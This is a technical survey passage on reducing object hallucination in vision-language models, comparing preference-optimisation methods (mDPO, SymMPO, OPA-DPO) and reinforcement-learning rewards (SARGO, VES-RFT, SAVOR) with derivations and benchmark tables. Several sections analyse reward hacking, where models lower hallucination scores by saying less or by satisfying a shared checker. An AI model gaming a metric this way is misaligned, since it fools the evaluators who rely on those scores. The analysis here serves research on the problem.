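mDPO's image comparison looks like the DPO loss with an image swapped in where the rejected answer used to be. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, objected that the derivation of DPO doesn't allow this swap. The normalising term Z in an answer's reward depends on the image as well as the prompt, so it cancels for two answers to one image but not for one answer under two images:

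r(I, y₁) − r(I, y₀) = β · log(π(y₁ | I) ÷ π₀(y₁ | I)) − β · log(π(y₀ | I) ÷ π₀(y₀ | I))

r(I, y₁) − r(I′, y₁) = β · log(π(y₁ | I) ÷ π₀(y₁ | I)) − β · log(π(y₁ | I′) ÷ π₀(y₁ | I′)) + β · log(Z(I) ÷ Z(I′))

mDPO simply drops the last term.

The algebra is right, but the consequences are milder than the objection suggests. The missing term, which Liu and colleagues call c, doesn't depend on the weights of the model in training, so leaving it out changes how strongly a pair of images pushes the model but never reverses the direction. At the start of training, mDPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With the missing term included, the weight would be 0.27 for a pair with c = 1 and 0.73 for a pair with c = −1. Liu and colleagues argue that equal weights make the model attend too much to uninformative images and too little to complex ones, but they did not estimate c for any real images.

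One can also treat the shortcut as an assumption about the reward. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to one image changes no preference between those answers. One can therefore always choose the constants so that Z equals 1 for every image, which makes mDPO's loss exact. But comparisons between answers can't establish whether these constants are the right ones for comparing images. This is a gap in the theory, though it doesn't show that the method should fail.

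Their other, more practical complaint is that mDPO's image comparison uses only the preferred answer, so that comparison never trains the model to reject a wrong answer.

### SymMPO: two images, each with its own answer

SymMPO, which Liu and colleagues proposed instead, pairs each image with the most similar one in the dataset, according to CLIP similarity, and obtains a good answer to the same question for each. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how the people in the picture know each other. One photograph shows two men and a woman at a dining table, and the other shows two men, a woman and a child. Each answer is right for its own picture but partly wrong for the other.

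If y is the answer for image I and y′ the answer for image I′, SymMPO makes two ordinary DPO comparisons:

L_pair = −log σ(Δ) − log σ(Δ′)

Δ is the reward of y minus the reward of y′ under image I. Δ′ is the reward of y′ minus the reward of y under image I′. Each difference uses only one image, so Z cancels in both.

This design also closes the loophole described in the mDPO paper. A model that ignores the image gives each answer the same reward under both images, so Δ′ equals −Δ. The loss then cannot fall below 1.39, its value before training. Learning to prefer the better-written answer does not lower the loss, because that answer is the rejected one in the other comparison.

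SymMPO adds three more terms: the ordinary DPO loss on a good and a bad answer to the original image, an anchor for each of the two good answers, and a small penalty, (Δ − Δ′)², which keeps the two margins similar. A pipeline of open models produces the answers. Qwen2.5-VL-32B first describes each image in detail. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then sorts the claims in LLaVA's own answers by whether they agree with the description, and writes a good answer from the claims that agree and a bad one from the rest.

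Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with DPO, mDPO and SymMPO on 21,400 image-prompt pairs. The table shows results in percent for the 7-billion-parameter model, including those for versions of SymMPO that lack one term. In the last column, higher is better.

| Training | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination | AMBER yes/no accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 56.2 | 71.8 |
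| DPO | 12.9 | 49.0 | 71.3 |
| mDPO | 19.9 | 50.0 | 80.6 |
| SymMPO | 19.5 | 42.7 | 82.6 |
| SymMPO without the two-answer comparison | 18.1 | 50.0 | 81.7 |
| SymMPO without the margin penalty | 21.1 | 54.2 | 82.0 |
| SymMPO without the anchors | 21.6 | 59.4 | 79.5 |

SymMPO beat mDPO on all three tests, but only slightly on two of them, and the difference on MMHal-Bench was seven of 96 answers. With the larger LLaVA-1.5, SymMPO again beat mDPO, by four answers.

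However, the model trained with ordinary DPO hallucinated least on Object HalBench, the only one of these tests that measures detailed free descriptions. Liu and colleagues attributed this to their data, saying the machine-written image descriptions missed fine details. But DPO used the same data, so the missing details alone don't explain why adding an image comparison made the result worse. The DPO model may have hallucinated less because it described less, though this is a guess, since the paper gives no coverage scores.

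The ablations also give little support to the theoretical argument. Without the two-answer comparison, which is the actual repair, accuracy on AMBER was still 81.7%, compared with 71.3% for DPO. Most of that gain must therefore come from the anchors, the extra answers they bring in, or the margin penalty. The margin penalty has a weight of only 0.0001 in the total loss, yet removing it added eleven answers with hallucinations on MMHal-Bench. A term that small may matter that much, but it is at least as likely that repeated training runs differ by several answers on this test.

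Liu and colleagues also varied the contrasting image. For both mDPO and SymMPO, similar, noisy and computer-generated images worked better than black or cropped ones. SymMPO did better than mDPO with every kind except black images, for which there is no meaningful answer to compare.

### OPA-DPO: corrections the model would never write

Preference training can fail to use the image, and it can also fail to learn from corrections like those in RLHF-V. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argued in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that DPO can hardly teach a correction that the starting model would almost never have written.

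Their argument starts from the KL penalty in DPO's objective:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) ÷ π₀(y))

If π₀(y) approaches zero for some answer while π(y) does not, the sum grows without limit. Yang and colleagues concluded that a model trained on this objective can never learn such an answer. This holds only in the limit, because a language model gives every answer some probability and the penalty grows only logarithmically as π₀(y) shrinks. Raising one answer's probability from one in a billion to 10% produces a divergence of about 1.7. With β = 0.1, that reduces the objective by 0.17, which a large enough reward could outweigh.

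Their account of what happens during training is more convincing. The DPO loss depends on how much an answer's probability has changed relative to the starting model, not on how likely the answer has become. An increase from one in a trillion to one in a billion counts as much as an increase from 0.01% to 10%, although only the latter changes what the model is likely to write. In both cases the loss for the pair becomes small and further updates shrink, so training can stall while the correction is still far too unlikely for the model to produce.

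OPA-DPO ("on-policy alignment") adds a step of ordinary supervised training before DPO:

1. The model writes answers to a set of prompts.
2. GPT-4V compares each answer with the image and a reference answer, rates the hallucinations in each sentence, and corrects them with as few changes as possible.
3. Supervised training teaches the model to reproduce both the corrected and the reference answers.
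4. DPO starts from this tuned model, which also replaces the original as π₀. Its preferred answers are the corrected and reference ones, and its rejected answers are the model's own from step 1.

The DPO step uses mDPO's two additions but replaces the cropped images with images that have 30% of their pixels masked. It also weights sentences by the severity of their errors.

Yang and colleagues checked the mechanism on 200 heavily corrected answers. DPO alone hardly made these answers more likely, but they became much more likely with the supervised tuning step. The average divergence per token from the original 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 was 0.039 after DPO alone, 0.276 after the tuning step and 0.371 after both. Nearly all of the movement towards the corrections came from supervised tuning, and DPO moved the model only a short distance from its starting point.

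### What the tuning step contributed

The training set contained 4,800 samples from RLAIF-V's data, whose preferred answers served as references. All figures are percentages for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 55.7 |
| Supervised tuning only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 28.0 |
| DPO without the tuning step | 22.6 | 48.0 | 23.0 |
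| OPA-DPO | 11.6 | 47.9 | 13.0 |
| RLAIF-V | 16.2 | 50.4 | 16.0 |

Adding the tuning step before DPO roughly halved the hallucination rate compared with DPO alone. Coverage was almost identical, so saying less cannot explain the difference. This is one of the cleaner results on preference training. The 13-billion-parameter model's hallucination rate on AMBER fell even more, from 27.5% to 12.8%, though the model lost two points of coverage.

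Supervised tuning alone halved the hallucination rate on Object HalBench and slightly raised coverage. The later DPO step halved the rate again but lowered coverage by 5 points. Instruction tuning can evidently reduce hallucination a good deal when the training answers stay close to what the model would have written.

The difference could also come from the amount of training on good answers, since the version without the tuning step received less of it. RLHF-V's extra training on VQAv2 had also reduced hallucinations without any feedback. Tuning a third version on an equal number of good but unrelated answers would show whether the tuning step has to use the same corrections that DPO uses later.

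The results also suggest a reason besides style why human-corrected answers worked so poorly for LLaVA-1.5 in the RLAIF-V experiments. If Yang and colleagues are right, the corrections had too low a probability under the model for DPO to teach them. Pairs of the model's own answers avoid this problem, but they can't correct a mistake that appears in all of them.

OPA-DPO made the model more cautious, as its authors acknowledge. On POPE's adversarial questions, precision rose from 89.1% to 95.6%, while accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. These figures imply that the model wrongly reported seeing 3% of absent objects, down from 10%, but missed 32% of present ones, up from 20%. On MMHal-Bench, 45% of the model's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 61% before training and 38% for RLAIF-V.

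Without the image comparison, a model trained with OPA-DPO got stuck repeating a phrase or sentence and never finished in 15.7% of the AMBER descriptions, compared with 0.6% for the full method. The share of Object HalBench responses with a hallucination rose only from 13.0% to 14.7%, but the share of object mentions that were hallucinated more than doubled, from 4.3% to 9.9%. Repetition could explain this pattern, since a model that repeats a sentence about an absent object adds a false mention each time. The image comparison may therefore help here as much by stabilizing training as by making the model use the image.

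Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same method. The OPA-DPO paper reported a score of 13.0% on Object HalBench for its 7-billion-parameter model, but Liu and colleagues measured 6.1% when they tested the released model for their SymMPO paper.

### Better contrasts

Most later methods still contrast images but use more instructive ones. In *RE-ALIGN*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025) take a good answer, blank out the words for objects, attributes and relations, and have a model fill the gaps using a similar image retrieved from the dataset. This produces a rejected answer with plausible mistakes, and the retrieved image serves as the rejected image. The gains were small. On POPE's random questions, LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 88.1 to 88.7 with 7 billion parameters and from 88.1 to 90.0 with 13 billion, while the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the adversarial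 questions stayed at about 85.1. Xing and colleagues did not count invented objects in free descriptions.

They and *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compare one answer under two images, as mDPO does. Evidently, some researchers still use this loss despite SymMPO's objection.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment*, searched about 17 million images for pairs whose CLIP embeddings are nearly identical but whose embeddings from DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, clearly differ. In one pair, the first image shows a butterfly facing left and the second shows a butterfly facing right. GPT-4o wrote a question for each pair and a matching answer for each image.

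After supervised tuning on this data, the model learns to prefer the right answer under each image, much as in SymMPO. A ranking loss also trains it to make each answer most likely with its own image, less likely with no image, and least likely with the other image of the pair. Training on 5,000 pairs reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's Object HalBench responses containing a hallucination from 55.7% to 12.3%. Ordinary DPO on the same data reduced it to 28.3%, and adding a comparison with cropped images reduced it to 26.0%.

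LLaVA-1.5's coverage on AMBER rose from 51.6% to 58.9%, but it rose just as much with ordinary DPO, so the gain came from the data. Qwen2-VL, a stronger model, lost coverage, dropping from 72.1% to 62.0%, while the share of its AMBER descriptions with a hallucination fell from 54.5% to 23.5%. LLaVA-1.5 also lost about 5 points on ScienceQA, a test of school science questions. Kim and Yoon point out that many of those questions don't depend on an image.

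Other methods also lose coverage, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *SARGO* when they retrained mDPO, OPA-DPO and SymMPO on newer models.

*Reducing Hallucination in Vision-Language Models via Stage-wise Preference Optimization under Distribution Shift* (Xu, 2026), from Meta, keeps the DPO loss unchanged and changes only the data. A vision-language model built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 first receives broad supervised training, then DPO on 50,000 to 120,000 harder pairs. In some pairs, the rejected answer is as detailed and fluent as the preferred one but contains a subtle error, such as a wrong spatial relation. Other pairs ask about something absent from the image, and the rejected answer treats it as present. If both answers are equally plausible as text, the model has to use the image to learn which is better, so this approach addresses the problem that motivated mDPO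 without needing a second image.

The evidence for it is thin. Three AI judges compared the model's answers before and after training on about 839 cases. The trained model won 33 to 38% of them and the earlier one 25 to 32%, a lead of 6 to 8 points. Most of the other cases were ties. The judges considered how informative an answer was as well as whether the image supported it. Xu did not report a hallucination rate or coverage.

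Researchers were still studying the problem two years after the image-removal experiment exposed it. *PEA-DPO* (Wu, Wang and He, 2026) found that models in multimodal preference training often fail to distinguish an image from a copy with the critical content removed. The paper proposes another loss that uses preferences between images, and reports that it substantially reduces hallucinations on three benchmarks.

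## SARGO: reinforcement learning scored against object annotations

DPO and most of its multimodal variants train on pairs of answers collected in advance. Reinforcement learning scores answers the model writes during training, so it addresses the model's current mistakes. LLaVA-RLHF used this approach in 2023, but its reward model often missed hallucinations. *SARGO* (Jinyu Li and colleagues, November 2026) replaces the reward model with a program that compares each description with COCO's object annotations. Its training algorithm builds on GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning.

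### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, scores them, and gives each one an advantage:

A = (r − μ) ÷ σ

Here r is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO compares each answer with the group's average, so it saves memory by not needing the second network that PPO used in LLaVA-RLHF.

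Suppose a photograph shows a brown dog on a blue sofa, with a window behind it and a rug on the floor, but no cushion. The model writes four descriptions, which get these invented rewards:

| Description | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A brown dog lies on a blue sofa by a window. | 0.9 | 1.34 |
| A brown dog lies on a blue sofa. | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| A dog lies on a sofa. | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| A brown dog lies on a blue sofa with a cushion, near a rug. | 0.3 | −1.34 |

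Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) proved in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. It therefore penalises "dog", "sofa" and "rug" in the last description as strongly as "cushion", although only the cushion is invented.

They also showed that the advantages in a group always sum to zero. All four descriptions mention "dog", so its rewards and penalties roughly cancel. But "rug" appears only in the worst description, so nothing offsets its penalty. If less obvious details tend to appear in longer descriptions that also contain errors, GRPO can teach the model to leave them out even when they are true.

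If all four descriptions had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the image.

### SARGO's reward

SARGO changes both how it scores a description and how it divides the advantage among the words. The score combines factuality, coverage and a check on length and repetition. Factuality is

F = 1 − 0.7 · (absent categories ÷ categories named) − 0.3 · a

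where a is 1 if the description names any absent category and 0 otherwise.

SARGO compares coverage with that of a description the untrained model wrote for the same image. If the new description covers less, ℓ is the share of the original coverage it loses. If it covers more, g is the share of the previously missing objects it adds. The reward is

R = q · (1 − √((D² + E²) ÷ 2))

D = 1 − (1 − ℓ) · F

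E = ½ + ½√ℓ − ½g

D and E measure how far the description falls short on factuality and coverage, so lower is better for both. Because of the factor 1 − ℓ, a description that loses half of the original coverage gets only half the credit for being factual. The square root penalizes small losses heavily. Losing 4% of the original coverage raises E by 0.1, as much as adding 20% of the missing objects lowers it.

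The factor q reduces the reward for very short or repetitive text. The length penalty applies only when a description has less than 35% as many words as the original. For repetition, SARGO compares the share of distinct words and short word sequences with the share in the original description. This should discourage a model from filling the space by repeatedly mentioning the same objects, as Lee found RLAIF-V doing. But longer texts usually repeat more words, so the check may also penalise a description for being longer than the original. If a description's diversity score is 4% short, the reward falls by 20%.

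The table applies the formula to the four descriptions of the kitchen photograph from the CHAIR example, assuming that the first is the untrained model's description and that q is 1 for all four. The last two columns compare the descriptions with one another, first by reward and then by factuality alone.

| Description | Real objects | Absent objects | F | Reward | Reward advantage | Factuality advantage |
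|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.53 | −0.04 | −0.96 |
| Short | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | −1.62 | 1.00 |
| Original without the vase | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Long | 7 | 2 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.90 | −1.03 |

The short description, which has a perfect CHAIR score, gets by far the lowest reward. The long one gets the highest. It scores slightly more than the description without errors because its three extra real objects outweigh the invented vase and knife. SARGO's reward therefore doesn't always favour the description with fewer hallucinations.

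### Weighting single words

SARGO assigns credit or blame to individual words by calculating each token's probability twice. The model first has only the image and the prompt, then also gets COCO's object labels, labels for background regions such as grass or sky, and the human captions. The ratio of the second probability to the first indicates how strongly the annotations support the word.

In the original kitchen description, the annotations might raise the probability of "bowl" from 0.20 to 0.50, a ratio of 2.5, and lower that of "vase" from 0.30 to 0.06, a ratio of 0.2. SARGO limits each ratio to between 1/3 and 3, so the ratio for "vase" becomes 1/3. It then divides each ratio by the geometric mean of the ratios for the whole description, which is 1 in this example.

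When a description's advantage is positive, SARGO multiplies each token's advantage by its ratio, so well-supported words get more credit. When the advantage is negative, SARGO divides by the ratio instead, which shrinks the penalty on "bowl" to 0.4 times its normal size and triples the penalty on "vase".

Unlike the reward, these weights apply to every word, including colours and positions. They are also less precise, because the ratio depends on wording as well as truth. If the captions say "couch", the annotations may lower the probability of "sofa" even though both words are right. A real object that no annotation mentions may also appear unsupported.

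SARGO uses the weights only when the reward advantage and the factuality advantage have the same sign. In the kitchen group, the signs match for the original description and the one without the vase. Within each of the other two descriptions, every word gets the same advantage. This makes sense for the short description, because its low reward comes from omissions and not from the words it contains.

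The rule is harder to justify for the long description. That description has a positive reward advantage, so SARGO reinforces the hallucinated "vase" and "knife" at full strength along with the seven real objects. The weights would have reduced those two words' share of the credit.

Even so, the rule helped in the experiments, where CHAIR_i on Object HalBench was 5.8% with the rule and 7.4% when Jinyu Li and colleagues used the weights for every description. One possible reason is that the weights have a geometric mean of 1, so their ordinary average is usually above 1. Descriptions with weighted words therefore tend to affect training more overall, and under the rule these are the descriptions in which factuality and the reward agree.

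### Results on Qwen3-VL-4B

In the main experiment, the researchers used SARGO to train Qwen3-VL-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Training made one pass through 10,000 COCO images, with eight descriptions per image, and took only about 156 updates. The researchers also trained the same model with mDPO, OPA-DPO and SymMPO, and with plain GRPO using SARGO's reward.

All figures in the table are percentages. The first three columns are from Object HalBench, and the last gives the share of sentences in which an AI judge found a hallucination.

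| Training | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | Coverage | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER coverage | Sentences with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 10.3 | 75.7 | 8.0 | 74.2 | 34.5 |
| GRPO, same reward | 45.3 | 10.3 | 75.3 | 7.2 | 71.5 | 25.2 |
| mDPO | 48.3 | 9.0 | 73.0 | 6.4 | 68.8 | 30.8 |
| OPA-DPO | 44.3 | 8.7 | 71.5 | 5.9 | 66.6 | 31.2 |
| SymMPO | 44.0 | 9.0 | 72.7 | 6.0 | 66.9 | 28.8 |
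| SARGO | 34.7 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 3.9 | 76.2 | 13.7 |

SARGO reduced the share of descriptions that mentioned an object absent from the image by 20 percentage points without reducing coverage. If the test used 300 descriptions, which is consistent with the percentages, the number mentioning an absent object fell from 165 to 104 with SARGO and to 136 with GRPO using the same reward. The word weights therefore account for about half of the improvement.

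All three preference methods lost coverage on AMBER. OPA-DPO lost the most, almost 8 points. SymMPO and SARGO hallucinated in nearly the same share of AMBER descriptions (36.5% and 36.7%), but SARGO's descriptions covered 9 points more of the annotated objects.

The comparison with GRPO is the fairest, because only the word weights differ. The preference methods did not train on SARGO's reward, and they kept the settings their developers had chosen for other models. Better settings might have narrowed the gap.

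SARGO also lowered CHAIR_s on two other models, from 54.7% to 35.3% on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and from 54.3% to 30.7% on Google's Gemma3-4B. Coverage rose slightly on both. The two Qwen models improved a little on the general benchmarks MME and MMStar.

### Whether good words in poor answers deserve protection

*Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the opposite choice about poor answers, applying the full penalty to every token so that training suppresses the whole answer. In good answers, it gives more credit to tokens that depend on the image and question.

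Jinyu Li and colleagues tried a similar arrangement in descriptions, using SARGO's weights only when both advantages were positive. Hallucinations appeared in 47.9% of the resulting AMBER descriptions, compared with 36.7% for full SARGO, while coverage was about the same. Concentrating the penalties on unsupported words therefore seems worthwhile in long descriptions, where true and false claims often appear together, but less useful in one-word answers, which have little correct text to protect from the penalty.

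The annotations helped much less when the researchers used them more directly. In addition to GRPO, they trained the model to match the word probabilities it would produce if it were given the annotations. This raised AMBER CHAIR from GRPO's 7.2% to 9.6%, which is worse than before training. They attribute this to the matching, which ignores whether an answer earned a good reward. Zhai and colleagues' account of instruction data suggests another reason, since a model that imitates a better-informed version of itself may learn to mention things it cannot see in the image. However, matching without GRPO had little effect in either direction, so this second explanation is only a possibility.

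### How omission lowers hallucination scores

The paper's most useful experiment may be the one that removed parts of the reward. In the table, the first two columns are from Object HalBench, the last two are from AMBER, and all figures are percentages.

| Reward | CHAIR_s | Coverage | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SARGO | 34.7 | 75.9 | 3.9 | 76.2 |
| Without the length and diversity check | 11.0 | 72.7 | 1.7 | 58.0 |
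| Without the coverage term | 30.7 | 68.3 | 4.1 | 62.3 |
| Without the factuality term | 51.0 | 79.9 | 5.6 | 77.2 |

Without the length and diversity check, the model had by far the lowest hallucination rates, and it would look like the best system if only CHAIR were reported. But according to Jinyu Li and colleagues, its answers were extremely short and had little useful content. Its coverage of AMBER's annotated objects was also 18 points lower than full SARGO's.

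Even a coverage score can miss this kind of loss. The model's coverage on Object HalBench was only 3 points lower, because the reward still encouraged it to name COCO's objects. On THRONE, which also uses COCO's categories, it scored slightly higher than full SARGO (82.9 against 82.3) when a simple majority of judgements decided each case. The loss was obvious only on AMBER, whose object list differs from the one in the reward.

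Coverage also has to be compared with the starting model's. The short-answer model's 58.0% on AMBER is higher than the roughly 50% Lee measured for RLAIF-V, but it is down from 74.2% for Qwen3-VL-4B, while RLAIF-V's base model started at 51.8%.

*Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger loss of coverage from rewarding InstructBLIP only for low CHAIR scores. CHAIR_i fell from 27.1% to 6.3%, but coverage also fell, from 71.3% to 20.6%. Rewarding a combination of precision and coverage instead gave a CHAIR_i of 6.8% and coverage of 70.2%. The two models have similar CHAIR_i scores, although the first names less than a third as many of the objects in the images as the second.

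Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, found the same problem with GRPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They scored models by the harmonic mean of coverage and the share of object mentions that were correct. On AMBER, GRPO lowered this score from 76.5 to 69.9. Only 4.9% of the original model's object mentions were hallucinated, so unless GRPO increased that rate, coverage must have dropped from 64% to about 55% or less. Two later variants of GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, did even worse.

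Plain GRPO lost less than 3 points of AMBER coverage in the SARGO experiments, where the reward included coverage and length. The models and annotations differ, but this suggests that such a reward prevents much of the omission even without word weights.

Long and colleagues proposed SCAPO, which scores each part of a sentence separately. A part that names an absent object gets a penalty, however many real objects it also names. A part that names only real objects earns a reward for each new object and a smaller one for repeated objects, and a part that names no objects gets a small penalty. These scores replace the group-based advantage, so a mistake at the end of a description no longer affects the words at the beginning.

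SCAPO raised the combined AMBER score to 82.8, almost entirely by increasing coverage from 64.0% to 73.2%. The hallucination rate barely changed, from 4.9% to 4.8%. SCAPO thus avoided the omission problem, but on AMBER it made the descriptions more complete without making them much more accurate.

### Training and testing on the same kind of labels

The main weakness in SARGO's results is that the reward closely resembles the test. Both use COCO's categories and count an object as present if it appears in COCO's labels or in the human captions. The training and test images are different, but some of SARGO's improvement may come from learning COCO's labelling habits, as may also be true of the list-trained models in Kaul and colleagues' study.

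Long and colleagues provide direct evidence that the choice of labels matters. They trained one model with SCAPO on COCO's annotations and another on their own labels, which mark 160 kinds of object as present or absent in each of 5,000 COCO images. An AI model made these labels, and people checked 30 images for each kind of object, repeating the process with new images until they found no errors. This check is fairly weak because labels with a 5% error rate would pass it about one time in five.

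| Labels used for the reward | Coverage, COCO labels | Coverage, 160 labels | AMBER coverage | Hallucination rate, 160 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 64.3 | 50.5 | 64.0 | 11.8 |
| COCO | 78.8 | 52.0 | 66.1 | 11.6 |
| The 160 labels | 73.7 | 69.6 | 73.2 | 9.4 |

Training on COCO's annotations raised coverage by 14.5 points on COCO's labels, but by only 1.5 points on the 160 labels and 2.1 on AMBER. The model had mainly learned to name the objects it was rewarded for naming. SARGO also raised AMBER coverage by only 2 points, so its descriptions probably did not become much more complete in general.

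The case for a real reduction in hallucination is stronger. SARGO halved the CHAIR score on AMBER, which uses other images and a different object list. In a test the paper calls "GPT-4-assisted", the judge was actually the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which compared the descriptions with Visual Genome's annotations. These include attributes and relations as well as objects. The share of sentences with a hallucination fell from 34.5% to 13.7%. A model that had only learned COCO's category names would be unlikely to improve so much on this test.

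The sentence test is still not fully independent. Visual Genome's photographs also come from COCO, and the judge may count a true detail as a hallucination if the annotations leave it out. The gain also depends on the model. On Gemma3-4B, the rate fell from 24.8% to 17.8%, but plain GRPO had already brought it down to 19.7%.

Jinyu Li and colleagues report no human evaluation. People could settle much of the question by checking SARGO's and GRPO's descriptions of photographs from outside COCO and counting both true and false statements.

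### Rewards from caption metrics and object detectors

SARGO needs annotated images, so Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether an object detector could supply the labels. They froze InstructBLIP and used PPO to train only 20 vectors placed in front of the prompt, plus a small layer that predicts the reward. With rewards based on COCO's annotations, CHAIR_s fell from 59.1% to 17.8%. With labels from YOLOv11x, a standard detector, it fell to 22.3%.

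Most of the benefit therefore remained without human labels, but this was an easy case because the detector was trained on COCO and recognises the same 80 categories as the test. It would not flag a hallucinated object outside those categories. The paper also does not report coverage for the detector-trained models, so it is unclear whether the detector's missed objects led them to mention fewer objects.

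When Nguyen and colleagues also scored captions on two measures of similarity to human captions, the text became more like human writing and CHAIR_i stayed about the same (6.8% without the measures and 6.9% with them). They gave one measure a low weight because it could favour short captions. Even without these measures, the average caption had shrunk from 110 to 81 tokens, which they attributed to the loss of redundant and invented details. The stable coverage supports this explanation for COCO's objects but doesn't show what happened to other details.

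A detector can also give a confidence score instead of a yes or no. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models*, used these scores to train a model to work out where a photograph was taken. Their reward is the detector's average confidence in the things the model mentions in its reasoning, multiplied by the overlap between those things and the ones in a reference explanation. If the detector gives three things confidences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, the average is 0.6. If the reference mentions four things, including two of those three, the overlap is 2/5 and the reward is 0.24.

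The detector, Grounding-DINO, can find objects described in ordinary words, so this reward is not limited to COCO's categories. The overlap also discourages the model from mentioning only one or two obvious objects, but it penalises true observations that the reference omits.

Removing this reward lowered the share of photographs placed within 25 kilometres of the correct location from 45.3% to 43.7%. The paper says its method substantially reduces hallucinations, but this comparison measures only location accuracy, and a model can name the right city even when some of the reasons it gives are invented.

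### Rewarding the effect of the image

In *VES-RFT*, Hou, Li and colleagues rewarded a model when the image made it less uncertain. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when a model is sure of one answer and highest when all answers are equally likely. The reward is the entropy without the image minus the entropy with it, or zero if the image makes the model less sure.

Suppose we ask a model whether an image contains a cat. Without the image, it gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each, for an entropy of 0.69. With the image, "yes" rises to 90% and the entropy falls to 0.33, so the reward is 0.36. The reward needs no labels, and like mDPO's image comparison, it encourages the model to respond to the image. But it would be the same if "no" had risen to 90%, so it doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

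Hou and colleagues therefore added a check against annotations and trained on the sum of the two with GRPO. For descriptions, *Supplementary Materials for VES-RFT* defines the check as 1 − CHAIR_i − CHAIR_s, with negative values set to zero. If CHAIR_s is calculated for each description separately, it is 1 whenever the description names an object that isn't in the image. The check is then 1 for a description with no invented objects and 0 for any other, however many it invents. It also doesn't measure coverage, so a description that names no objects scores 1.

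On the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, CHAIR_s fell by 12.8 points and CHAIR_i by 1.8. Paper Notes' *VES-RFT*, a summary of the paper, reports a final CHAIR_s of 42.8%, compared with 47.6% without the uncertainty reward and 51.0% without the check against annotations. It also reports that coverage on AMBER fell only from 51.6% to 50.6%. The loophole in the check evidently did not cause much omission here, perhaps because training also penalised the model for moving too far from its starting point.

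Using the same checker for training and evaluation is more likely to hide reward hacking than to prevent it, although the supplement describes this as a safeguard. If a model learns to satisfy the checker without becoming more faithful, its evaluation score will still improve.

The measure of uncertainty can also include the model's stated confidence. *SAVOR* (2026) rewards a model when its confidence matches its accuracy and penalises high confidence in claims that the image does not support. It also reduces the reward with each token to discourage padding. SARGO instead needed a penalty for answers that were too short, so a length rule that prevents one kind of reward hacking could encourage another.

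## Reasoning models and commercial systems

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers often train them with GRPO or a similar algorithm, using a reward for a correct final answer in the right format. This reward does not depend on the content of the reasoning, whereas SARGO's reward scores a description against the objects in the image. Suppose a user asks what colour the sofa in a photograph is, and the model writes that a dog and a cat are lying on a blue sofa, so the answer is blue. There is no cat in the photograph, but the answer is correct, so training makes the whole text more likely, including the false claim about the cat.

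### Hallucination after answer-only training

*Ground What You See* (Pan, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compared the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with two copies trained further, one with supervised training and one with plain GRPO. Higher is better in every column of the table. VideoHallucer tests resistance to hallucination in videos, MathVista tests visual mathematics, and MMVU tests expert-level understanding of videos.

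| Further training | VideoHallucer | POPE | MathVista | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5 | 84.4 | 63.7 | 57.6 |
| Supervised | 43.5 | 82.2 | 54.7 | 62.7 |
| Plain GRPO | 42.3 | 83.6 | 69.3 | 62.1 |

GRPO improved the model at mathematics and video questions but lowered its scores by 4.2 points on VideoHallucer and 0.8 on POPE. Pan and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning can introduce hallucinations. However, supervised training also lowered both scores, and lowered POPE more than GRPO did, so the decline may be a side effect of any further training. The POPE differences are small enough to be due to chance, and neither test measures invented details in free descriptions.

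### Three suspected causes

Pan and colleagues named three causes and designed a remedy for each.

**Visual misinterpretation.** If the model misdescribes the image at the start of its reasoning, the later steps build on the mistake. It can also treat irrelevant details as evidence. The remedy is to have the model plan where to look and write a caption before reasoning, and to reward the caption separately.

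**Limited exploration.** Rewarding an answer the model already prefers makes it more confident, while penalising an answer spreads probability over the alternatives. Too many easy questions can therefore make the model overconfident. Pan and colleagues generated 64 answers to each question and kept the half whose rewards varied most. With a right-or-wrong reward, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. It is 0.25 for a question the model gets right 32 times out of 64 and 0.06 for one it gets right 60 times.

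Training samples can conflict, because an update on one question also changes the model's answers to others and can create false associations between unrelated questions. The researchers estimated this influence by comparing the directions in which two questions would push the model's last layer. They added a loss term that separates pairs with very similar directions and brings very dissimilar pairs closer together.

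### The caption reward

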